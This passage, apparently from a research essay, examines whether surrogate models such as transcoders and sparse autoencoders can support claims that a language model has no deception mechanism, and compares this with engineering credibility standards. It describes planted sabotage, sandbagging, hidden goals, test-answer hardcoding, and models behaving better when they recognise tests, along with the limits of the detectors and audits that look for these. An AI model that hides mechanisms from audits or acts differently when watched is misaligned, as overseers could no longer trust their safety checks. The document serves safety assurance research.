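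Researchers have had to design each proof by hand, which is a practical obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, a program could build such a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reproduces several layers at once. On a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features often act on the same neuron. Adding a training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, but this was still not enough to give a useful bound for the whole model.

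Useful compact proofs of overall accuracy therefore exist only for very small networks, which have a single layer of attention or hidden neurons and perform one simple mathematical task. Current methods cannot produce such a proof even for the story-writing model, which is tiny by commercial standards.

### Surrogates that equal the original on every input

If a surrogate matches the original's prediction on every possible input, the proof needs no error terms. This is possible for ensembles of decision trees, in which many trees vote. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above $30,000. The thresholds in these tests divide all inputs into a finite number of boxes, and the vote is the same everywhere inside a box. A single tree with enough tests to identify the box can therefore reproduce every prediction. Vidal and Ferry cite Vidal and Schiffer's (2020)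 born-again trees as an example.

Anything proved about the single tree's predictions is also true of the ensemble's, but the tree may be too large for anyone to read. Ten inputs with nine thresholds each divide the input space into ten billion boxes, and merging neighbouring boxes that have the same prediction may not reduce that number enough.

Another option is to keep an ensemble but use fewer trees. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that does this without changing any prediction:

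1. Choose a small set of trees, with new voting weights, that matches the original on a short list of inputs.
2. Search all possible inputs for one on which the two ensembles disagree.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and choose the trees again.
4. Stop when the search proves that no disagreement exists.

Exact simplification also works for some neural networks. If x is always between −1 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 3) always outputs zero, so an engineer can delete it. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + 3) always outputs x + 3, so an engineer can merge it into the next layer. Finding such neurons requires solving a hard optimisation problem, and Vidal and Ferry note that the size of modern networks limits the direct use of these methods.

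An ensemble can be simplified further if the result has to match the original only on plausible inputs. In a variant by Yajima and Matsui (2026), the guarantee covers a region that contains a chosen share of the data. A claim about unusual inputs then needs separate evidence, because the original and simplified ensembles may disagree outside that region.

### Checking that two networks stay within a set distance

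Exact equality leaves little room to simplify most neural networks. A weaker requirement is that the two networks' outputs differ by at most a set amount δ on every input in a given region. To check this, researchers give both networks the same input, subtract one output from the other, and use a verification program to bound the difference across that region.

The program has to account for the fact that both networks receive the same input. If one network computes x and the other computes 0.9x, for x between 0 and 1, their outputs never differ by more than 0.1. A program that tracks only the range of each output, 0 to 1 for the first and 0 to 0.9 for the second, can only show that the difference is at most 1.

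In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied this method to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, mainly for GPT-2. Around each test sentence, they built a region of activations that includes those produced by replacing words with synonyms. For the autoencoder at layer 1, they could typically prove that no number in the reconstructed activations differed from the original by more than 1. This guarantee is loose, since the synonyms changed GPT-2's own activations by similar amounts. The proven error bounds were looser in later layers and generally looser for transcoders. Direct searches also found larger errors in later layers, so the bounds there are not loose only because the verification program overestimates errors.

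Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the errors the program could not rule out. This cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

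These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Combining them would require a proof that every possible output of one block lies inside the region checked for the next. At layer 6, the checked region was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of statement about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, but again only for small changes to one input. So far, researchers can prove something about every input to a tiny network, or about a tiny region of inputs to one layer of a larger network, but not about every input to a large network.

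### A proof about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Its designers calculated a table that scores five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp left or right turn, for a large grid of situations. The table takes up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then used their verification program, Reluplex, to prove, among other properties, that in most of the networks "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances, angles and speeds.

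The proof doesn't show that the table has this property. The lowest score wins, so a network that gives "clear of conflict" a 12 and a sharp left turn a 10 recommends the turn. If each score can differ from the table's by up to 3, the table's scores could be 9 and 13, and the table would recommend no turn. To extend the proof to the table, someone would have to show that the differences are too small to change which score is lowest at any grid point in the range. For the same reason, a table with no faults would not guarantee that the networks are safe.

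The aircraft would carry the networks, so a proof about them is more useful than one about the table. But the proof covers only a single instruction and assumes exact inputs. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on sensor errors, how quickly and sharply the aircraft turns, what the other aircraft does, and every later instruction. A network could satisfy the proved property and still produce a turn instruction too late. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers would need to connect the networks to a model of the aircraft's motion, which is another surrogate with its own error.

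## Argue from a surrogate that something harmful is absent

Nobody can yet prove much about every input to a large language model, so a claim that such a model has no mechanism for deception has to rest on a search. Researchers look through a replacement model, find no such mechanism, and conclude that the original has none either. In full, the argument is:

1. The researchers searched the replacement model for a deception mechanism and found none.
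2. If the replacement model had one, the search would have found it.
3. If the original had one, the replacement model would have it too.
4. So the original has no deception mechanism.

Line 3 is the bridging claim. Researchers can check a mechanism they find in the surrogate by intervening on the original, but if the surrogate is missing a mechanism, they have no candidate to test.

Barez and colleagues reject this inference in their survey. They consider even the weaker conclusion, that nobody found the mechanism in the proxy, far from a useful guarantee when safety is critical. They suggest improving proxies by training them to pass interchange interventions, and looking for a theorem that limits how much a proxy's internal steps can differ from the original model's at a given reconstruction error. Such a theorem would probably need further conditions, because the XOR network's cross-layer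 transcoder had no reconstruction error and still lacked a step.

Line 2 can fail when the search covers only part of the model. The survey describes a hypothetical search that covers 30% of a model's computation. Suppose the chance that the model has a deception mechanism was 10% before the search. Suppose also that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the search always recognises it if it is in the part covered. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.9), or 7.2%.

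Researchers also have to choose which features to examine. The survey describes a team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses others with innocent descriptions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar problem in Gemma-2-9B after telling it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked an autoencoder's features by how closely each matched a probe for truth, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe. Selecting features by what they represent can therefore miss most of the features the answer depends on.

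### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a deception mechanism is active on one input in 100,000, and the transcoder misses it so completely that its error on those inputs is 100%. If those inputs weigh the same as others, they add

100% × 1/100,000 = 0.001%

to the normalised average error. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, so the missed mechanism would raise it to 11.501%. Inputs with larger activations weigh more when the error is squared. But even if these outputs were ten times as large as usual, and so weighed 100 times as much, the mechanism would add only about 0.1%.

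The average alone could rule out such a miss only if the total error were below 0.001%, less than a ten-thousandth of 11.5%. Rare features are also among the last that a surrogate is likely to learn. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work showing that whether an autoencoder learns a feature depends predictably on how often the feature occurs.

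### What the unexplained remainder could contain

The remainder is the part of the original's activations that the surrogate fails to reproduce. Engels and colleagues studied it for autoencoders of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear formula, which explained between 15% and 72% of the variation, depending on the autoencoder. They then divided the remainder into three parts:

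- features that a larger autoencoder would learn;
- other errors that the linear formula can predict;
- nonlinear errors, which the formula can't predict.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, so a larger surrogate may not remove it. It also affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so researchers can't dismiss it as harmless noise. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. Finding nothing harmful in two autoencoders of different sizes is therefore weaker evidence than finding nothing in two independent searches.

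The remainder, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, can hold most of the signal for a harmful behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe that distinguishes correct code from code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. The remainder held 74% of the probe's signal. Removing the 50 most relevant features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations.

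Other detectors lose less performance when they use a surrogate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that lie detectors for Gemma-2-27B usually worked about as well, or slightly worse, with autoencoder features instead of the original activations. But a small average loss can still matter. In *ObserverBench* (2026), a detector looked for attacks among solutions to programming problems. Its chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless case was 98.3% with the original activations and 95.4% with their reconstruction. In simulated audits that could check only 2% of cases, the average number of missed attacks rose from 2.05 to 4.79.

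A surrogate can also omit the causes of failure because of how researchers choose it. They usually select circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) restored some components that the published name circuit leaves out. The enlarged circuit reproduced the model's exact wrong answers much more often, but matched its correct answers about as often as before.

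### Change the remainder and watch the behaviour

With prompts on which the original shows the behaviour, researchers can test directly whether it depends on the remainder:

1. Remove the remainder and check whether the behaviour disappears.
2. Make a different change of the same size and check whether the behaviour survives.
3. Copy the remainder from a prompt that triggers the behaviour into a similar prompt that does not, and check whether the behaviour appears.

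The second test is a control, because removing the remainder can damage the whole model. In a study of feature circuits described by Shi and colleagues, removing the remainder from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A model too damaged to write a sentence would also stop deceiving, but this would not show where the mechanism for deception was. Tiwari and colleagues therefore interpret an intervention only if the model still gives a valid answer.

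Random noise is a poor control for autoencoder errors. According to Engels and colleagues, one study found that these errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, which are the fairer control.

If the behaviour persists without the remainder, the surrogate's features are enough to produce it, and searching those features could reveal its cause. If removing the remainder eliminates the behaviour but the controls do not, line 3 is in doubt for behaviours of that kind.

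A company could also leave the remainder out of its product. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* asks whether someone would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed a deception circuit. One reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9% could run only that part. The surrogate would then be the target system, and the argument would no longer need line 3. Another reader objected that existing explanations capture perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts they cover. The essay's author added that the exact values of an autoencoder's features could carry information that their labels omit. For now, the product would also be much worse, since Anthropic's replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time on its test prompts.

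All three tests need examples of the behaviour, and people who believe it is absent don't have any. They can create some by training the behaviour into a copy of the model.

### Planted behaviours

A positive control is a test on a case where the researchers already know there is something to find. For example, one team trains hidden behaviours into some copies of a model and leaves others clean. A second team, which doesn't know which copies are which, searches them all. It is scored on the share of planted behaviours it finds and the share of clean copies it flags by mistake. The second measure is needed because a team that flagged every copy would have a perfect detection rate without being able to tell which copies were clean.

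Several groups have run such tests since 2025, mostly to compare auditing methods:

- Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested AI agents as auditors. One investigated a model with a hidden goal, using conversation, a search of the training data and interpretability tools. Another held hundreds of conversations with models that had other planted behaviours.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors had five models and 160 working hours, and could use conversations and activation probes.
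- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models and about 2,100 automated test conversations with each.
- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in four ways each. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.
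- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) took 13 smaller AuditBench models and tested its method, which needs no surrogate, on the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

| Test | Planted cases found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agent with interpretability tools | 13% of single runs, 42% when pooling many runs | – |
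| Anthropic, conversations only | 7 of 10 | – |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | – |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | 7 of 7 | – |

The best tool in AuditBench uses no surrogate and instead writes many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but the text-continuation tool reached 15 in 16. With a model that hardcoded test answers, the autoencoder showed features for programming-contest problems, but the agent still didn't work out what the model was doing. So a search can fail at line 2 even when the surrogate contains a useful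 clue.

In a 2026 Anthropic experiment on a different task, AI predictors judged whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Here too, predictors with an autoencoder or another tool for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the conversation. The main evidence for such tools is the 2025 hidden-goal test, where Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to success. None of these experiments tested a whole replacement model, so they don't provide a detection rate for the search in the argument above.

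### From a detection rate to a probability

If a team plants deception in 20 copies of a model and its search of the replacement models finds it in all 20, the detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/20), or 86%, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in the 59-run rule.

Suppose that 10% of models like the real one have a deception mechanism and that the search never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the mechanism, and at a detection rate of 86% the search misses 14 of them. It also finds nothing in the 900 models without the mechanism. So when the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the mechanism is 14/914, or about 1.5%.

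| Planted cases, all found | Detection rate, at least | Probability left after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.6% |

A perfect score on three models is therefore weak evidence about the detection rate. With the 58% detection rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result would lower the original 10% only to 4.5%. With the 35.5% rate from ordinary chat, it would lower it only to 6.7%.

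Repeating the search helps less than it would if the runs were independent. If each run of Anthropic's agent had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Pooling many runs raised the success rate to only 42%, perhaps because the agents tended to fixate on early ideas.

The assumption of no false alarms is also strong. If the search flags half of the clean models, only 450 of the 900 receive a clean result, and the remaining probability doubles to 14/464, or 3%. A team might investigate and dismiss these alarms, but it could also dismiss a real mechanism. The detection rate should therefore be measured for the whole procedure, including how the team decides which alarms to ignore.

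The starting 10% has to come from other evidence. Someone who starts at 50% would still be at about 12% after the same clean result.

### Why planted cases may be easier to find

The calculation assumes that the search finds natural mechanisms as often as planted ones. If it finds natural ones only half as often, the detection rate falls from 86% to 43%, and the remaining probability rises from 1.5% to 6%.

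One reason planted behaviours may differ from natural ones, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, is that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Planting a behaviour can also leave other traces. One AuditBench model was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had it write the user's next message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour.

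Detection rates also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. A team that tested only the easiest group would overestimate its ability to detect planted behaviour in the others.

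Selection can also make the cases easier. The seven models in the fine-tuning study had to show their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their sabotaging models to hide, and the sabotage spread to coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Even so, the automated agent alone identified only one of the three models, because averages over thousands of conversations hid the few incriminating ones. The human auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

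Planted cases can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues had a team train models to fool the auditors, and they note that sandbagging that arises by accident might be easier to detect. Tests on planted cases can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well auditors would detect natural ones, depending on how the planting team works.

Researchers who test a replacement model by planting a behaviour need to prepare the surrogate as carefully as the behaviour. If they add many triggered examples to the transcoder's training text, it will learn features that it would have missed in a real case. A transcoder fitted before the planting is also a poor choice, because it is out of date. The test is fairer if they fit a new transcoder to each planted copy, using the same method and text as for the real model, and keep the trigger as rare as a natural one might be.

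### Wording the claim

Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state what share of the features, behaviours or computation the researchers examined, and with which tools. For example, researchers should write that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. The table applies the same principle to a replacement model.

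| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A search of 1,000 features on 10,000 prompts found nothing | We found no deception mechanism among these features on these prompts |
| The same search found 20 of 20 planted mechanisms | The search finds at least 86% of mechanisms like the planted ones, with 95% confidence |
| The search flagged none of 20 clean copies | The false-alarm rate on similar copies is at most 14%, with 95% confidence |
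| The planted behaviours survived when the researchers removed the remainder | The surrogate's features are enough to produce these behaviours |

Together, these results support a statement about mechanisms like the planted ones, if that statement specifies the model version, the kinds of behaviour planted and the assumed starting probability. They don't support the broader statement that the model has no deception mechanism. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues say that their audit would detect a current Claude model overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic, but they leave concealed sabotage to future work.

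## Decide whether the evidence is enough for the decision

A 1.5% chance that a language model has an undetected deception mechanism may be acceptable if the model drafts emails, but not if it controls a chemical plant. Engineers demand more rigorous evidence when a decision depends heavily on a model, or when a wrong decision would do great harm. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) gives this as the principle behind V&V 40, its standard for models of medical devices.

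### V&V 40 and the FDA's nine steps

The current edition of V&V 40 dates from 2018, though ASME now calls it VVUQ 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its own guidance on the standard and issued the final version in November 2023. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar for manufacturers, goes through its nine steps:

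1. State the question of interest, which must be specific and about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. "Does this implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is specific enough.
2. State the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question, such as laboratory or animal tests.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
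4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect, such as software tests, estimates of numerical error and comparisons with experiments.
5. For each kind, define levels of rigour and pick a target level that matches the risk.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results are enough, taking into account how close the predictions come to the safety limit.
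9. Write a report on the model's credibility.

In step 5, for example, a manufacturer that plans to compare its model with laboratory tests could test one sample of the device, several samples, or enough to draw a statistical conclusion. A medium model risk could justify testing several samples. Step 6 makes it harder to lower the standard after disappointing results, and the FDA recommends that manufacturers discuss the plan with the agency during that step.

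This guidance covers models based on physical laws or known mechanisms, but not those that rely on machine learning alone. FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same ideas to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. Its two invented examples show how influence and consequence combine.

In one example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other example, an AI system checks from images whether every vial of a drug contains the right volume, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could cause serious medication errors, so the consequence is still high, but the independent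 measurement lowers the model's influence and the risk is medium. The manufacturer therefore needs less evidence about the AI system, even though the system is no more accurate.

### NASA's criticality matrix and its eleven factors

NASA wrote its standard for models after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The current version is Revision B, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). It includes a suggested matrix for deciding how strictly a project should follow the standard:

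| Model's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

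"Full" means the project should meet every requirement. "Discretion" means managers decide together with NASA's technical authority, and "optional" means there is no pressing reason to apply the standard. A model's influence is controlling when there are no data from the real system or a similar one and no other model to compare it with, and negligible when there are ample test data from the real system.

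NASA also grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern how the model was built, such as the origin of its data, and six concern a particular use of it, such as how well the analysts know which inputs matter most. NASA advises against combining the grades. If a model scores 4 on four factors and 0 on validation, its average across those five is 3.2, which would hide that nobody has compared it with anything.

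For validation, a grade of 4 requires good agreement with the real system in its operating environment, for every output and across the whole range of use. A surrogate can also earn a grade by agreeing with a more detailed model, but only if that model meets the conditions for the same grade. For example, if engineers have compared their full model of the hospital only with a similar building, the full model earns a 2. An emulator that reproduces the full model perfectly can't then earn more than a 2 by agreeing with it.

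In a handbook for the standard, NASA (2026) also says that a surrogate of a simulation inherits all the simulation's assumptions and limitations and adds its own. Machine-learning surrogates face the same evaluation as other models when they support critical decisions. Their developers should also show, among other things, that the training data include abnormal conditions and are not so clean that the surrogate fails on noisy real inputs.

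### Sandia's maturity model

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, published its Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007, and its researchers still cited that version in 2024. It has six elements, each graded from 0 to 3: how well the simulation represents the system's geometry, how well it represents the physics, whether the software is correct, how large the numerical errors are, how well the results match experiments, and how thoroughly the analysts have quantified uncertainty.

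In *Advancing Model Credibility for Linked Multi-Physics Surrogate Models*, Schunk, McMurray and Gonzales tried Sandia's existing assessment process on a surrogate for aerodynamics and structural vibration. The process's six elements were a useful basis, but the test data needed for validation were often missing. The process also did not adequately cover peer review or the surrogate's connections with other programs, and it often needed a specialist, which made it slow for early design work. The researchers therefore developed a shorter assessment for early design, which takes less than two to three hours and is not meant to replace the full process.

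Even a short assessment can catch a serious fault. In one sample result, a model that updated its state every 0.01 seconds ran in 0.63 seconds and had an error of 0.0137. Increasing this time step to 0.1 seconds cut the running time by 0.04 seconds but raised the error to more than 10³⁶.

### No universal error threshold

None of these frameworks sets a level of error acceptable for every model. The FDA decides the necessary level of credibility case by case, and NASA leaves acceptance criteria to each project, subject to approval by its technical authority. The original version of NASA's grading scale assessed the results, and the rigour of the work behind them, against factors that affect how people judge credibility. NASA (2010) stressed that the scale did not measure credibility itself.

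For validation, NASA requires at least that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurement overlap. This alone is a weak test, because a prediction with a wider uncertainty range passes more easily. Suppose the hospital's measured sway is 95 ± 2 millimetres. A prediction of 80 ± 5 millimetres fails, but 80 ± 25 passes. That wider range extends to 105 millimetres, so it can't show that the sway stays below the limit of 100.

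The decision and its safety margin must determine the acceptable error. For a claim about failure rates or the absence of a mechanism, someone must decide what probability of failure is tolerable before anyone can say how much testing is enough.

### A neural network for the NACA 0012 aerofoil

The NACA 0012 is a symmetrical wing section that engineers use as a standard test for airflow simulations. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) trained a neural network to predict the wing section's lift and drag coefficients, which are the forces adjusted for air density, speed and wing size. The network's inputs were the angle at which the wing meets the air and the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of the effects of the air's momentum to those of its viscosity.

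The training data came from simulations at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and at angles from −10 to 10 degrees. The team left out steeper angles, where the air starts to separate from the wing and some simulations did not converge. They compared the simulations and the network with published wind-tunnel measurements.

In slides for the same study, Kirsch and colleagues describe using a version of Sandia's framework adapted for machine learning. It replaces the check on geometry with a check on whether the training data represent the cases of interest, and the check on the physics equations with one on whether training preserves the physics that matters. They also wrote a datasheet recording the data's origin and limits.

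Their formula for the total uncertainty in the comparison is

U = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_exp² + U_surr²)

where the four parts are:

- U_num, the simulation's numerical error, which they estimated by repeating the simulations on finer meshes;
- U_input, the uncertainty in the simulation's settings, such as the turbulence of the incoming air, which they did not estimate;
- U_exp, the uncertainty in the experiment, which they took to be 0.004 for the lift coefficient because repeated measurements varied by up to that much;
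- U_surr, the variation in the network's predictions over 100 runs.

Because the formula squares each part, the largest one dominates. For example, if we leave out U_input, as the team did, and U_num is 0.01, U_exp is 0.004 and U_surr is 0.002, the total is 0.0110. A perfect network (U_surr = 0) would reduce it only to 0.0108.

The network's errors against the wind tunnel closely followed the simulation's, so most of the network's error came from the simulation. Training on more results from the same simulation would therefore have done little to make its predictions more accurate. The relative error was below 20% over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift predictions near zero degrees, where the true lift is almost zero, so even a tiny error is relatively large.

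The network had more difficulty near the edges of the training range, where the uncertainty was also relatively high. At a Reynolds number of 4 million, between two training values, its predictions were about as accurate as at the training values. The team didn't test it outside the training range. Their uncertainty ranges were too narrow and missed much of the experimental data. Omitting U_input may be one reason.

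At some angles, the network was closer to the experiment than the simulation was. The network learned only from the simulation, so at those angles its own error happened to offset some of the simulation's. In *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) hold that a surrogate always has lower fidelity than the model that generated it. The network's result is compatible with this because they use "fidelity" to mean the information a model contains about the real system.

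Kirsch and colleagues call the network's error substantial but arguably manageable, and advise users to correct for it or allow extra margin. A 15% error in drag might be acceptable for ruling out poor designs early on, but it could be dangerous in a final estimate of how much fuel an aircraft must carry.

### Simulation in the approval of automated vehicles

Manufacturers can also use simulations as part of their evidence when they seek EU approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. This helps with situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from between parked cars.

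In return, manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible. They document the models, data and assumptions, show that their staff are competent to use the tools, check the software, compare its results with physical tests, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The approval authority reviews this evidence, and physical tests remain part of the process. As in NASA's matrix, the scrutiny depends on how much the simulation influences the safety assessment and how serious an error would be. The regulation doesn't set one accuracy figure for all simulations.

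### Surrogate evidence in system cards and safety cases

AI developers have no equivalent of V&V 40 for claims that rest on a replacement model. They publish evidence mainly in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to investigate whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found that features for fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such features in the real model and repeated some of the tests, harmful behaviour became more common in some cases. This suggests that recognising the tests had made the original results look somewhat better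 than they should. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic investigated particular odd behaviours using autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which researchers draw from replacement models.

In both cards, this evidence supplements a much larger set of behavioural tests, and Anthropic doesn't use it to claim that a harmful mechanism is absent. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4, which resembles a safety case, also relies mainly on behavioural evidence, limits on the model's abilities, and safeguards such as monitoring. So far, developers have used surrogates more like the AI system that checks vials than like the model that alone decides who goes home.

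### One support among several

Surrogate evidence is worth including mainly because it can fail in different ways from behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it, while its features still reveal the recognition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and behavioural tests would find 80% of such mechanisms. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 2.2%. Suppose also that a search of the surrogate would find half of the mechanisms that the tests miss. If that search finds nothing either, the chance falls to 1.1%.

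But if the search finds only mechanisms that the behavioural tests would also have found, the chance stays at 2.2%, no matter how many it finds. In experiments with planted behaviours, researchers should therefore report how many of those behaviours the surrogate revealed and the other tests missed. So far, interpretability tools have helped in some of these experiments and added little in others.

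One argument against relying on such evidence is that nobody has published a detection rate for searches of a whole replacement model. Such a model can omit a step of the real model's computation even when their outputs match perfectly. People may also trust a detailed graph of a model's reasoning more than the graph's accuracy justifies.

A surrogate can have a large influence on a decision even when it is only one of several pieces of evidence. Suppose a committee still has doubts about a model after the behavioural tests, then approves it because a search of the surrogate found nothing. The surrogate decided the outcome, even if it takes up two pages of a 200-page report. Committees can check for this by making a provisional decision without the surrogate evidence. If adding that evidence turns a refusal into an approval, it needs the rigour appropriate to a controlling influence.

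Evidence of danger depends less on the surrogate's overall quality than evidence of safety does. If a surrogate points to a harmful mechanism and researchers confirm it by intervening on the original model, the finding holds even if the surrogate is poor in general. A surrogate too weak to justify approving a release can therefore still be a good reason to delay it.

### A worked assessment

The company, test results and uses in the table are invented for illustration. The company wants to use one replacement model of its language model for two decisions. The replacement chooses the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

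| | Low-stakes use | High-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Suppressing five features shortens the model's long apologies in customer emails without adding false statements | The model has no mechanism for deceiving a chemical plant's engineers, so it can change the plant's safety software unattended |
| Role of the surrogate | Suggests which features to suppress. Tests on the original model decide whether to use the change | Provides the main evidence |
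| Consequence of error | Some awkward or mistaken emails, which staff can correct | An explosion or a toxic leak |
| Evidence held | In the original model, the change shortened the apology in 280 of 300 random emails and added a false statement to none | A search of the surrogate found no deception mechanism. The same search found 7 of 7 planted mechanisms and flagged none of 7 clean copies |
| Gap | Other languages and unusual complaints | Natural mechanisms that are harder to find than planted ones, and everything the surrogate leaves out |
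| Verdict | Enough for emails of the kind tested, with regular checks | Not enough |

The poor match between the two models hardly matters for the emails, because the company tested the change on the original model. The change added no false statements in 300 random emails, so the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. In NASA's terms, the surrogate's influence is negligible and the consequence of error is minor, so the matrix makes the full standard optional. This conclusion applies only until the company retrains the model.

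For the chemical plant, the surrogate has a controlling influence on the decision, and a wrong decision would have catastrophic consequences. Suppose the search method found 7 of 7 planted mechanisms, and natural mechanisms are as easy to find as planted ones. A search that finds nothing could still lower the chance that a natural mechanism is present only from 10% to 3.7%.

If the plant's owners would accept a chance of 0.1%, the search would need a detection rate of at least 99.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to plant about 330 mechanisms and find them all.

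The company would probably do better to change how it uses the model, for example by having engineers review and test each software change the model proposes before installing it. A bad change could still cause an explosion, but the decision to install it would no longer depend mainly on the surrogate.

The company would also need to support a different safety claim, that the review catches dangerous changes whatever their cause, rather than that the model has no deception mechanism. It could test this directly by slipping harmful changes in among the ordinary proposals. If it inserted 300 varied examples and the engineers caught them all, it could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of similar changes. Changes that a capable model had designed to pass the review would need a separate test, in which another model or a team of experts tries to get harmful changes past the engineers.
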